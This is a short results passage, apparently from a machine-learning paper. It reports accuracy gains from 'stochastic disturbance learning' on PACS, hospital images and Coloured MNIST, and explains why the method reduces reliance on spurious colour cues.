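Compared with ordinary training, stochastic disturbance learning raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.8% on PACS and from 94.7% to 95.4% on the hospital images. On Coloured MNIST it reached 58.8%, almost the same as IRM, even though it does not penalise the network for relying on a cue that varies between domains. This is probably because it focuses on images with a high loss. Once a network has begun to rely on colour, these are mostly digits whose colour does not fit the usual pattern.
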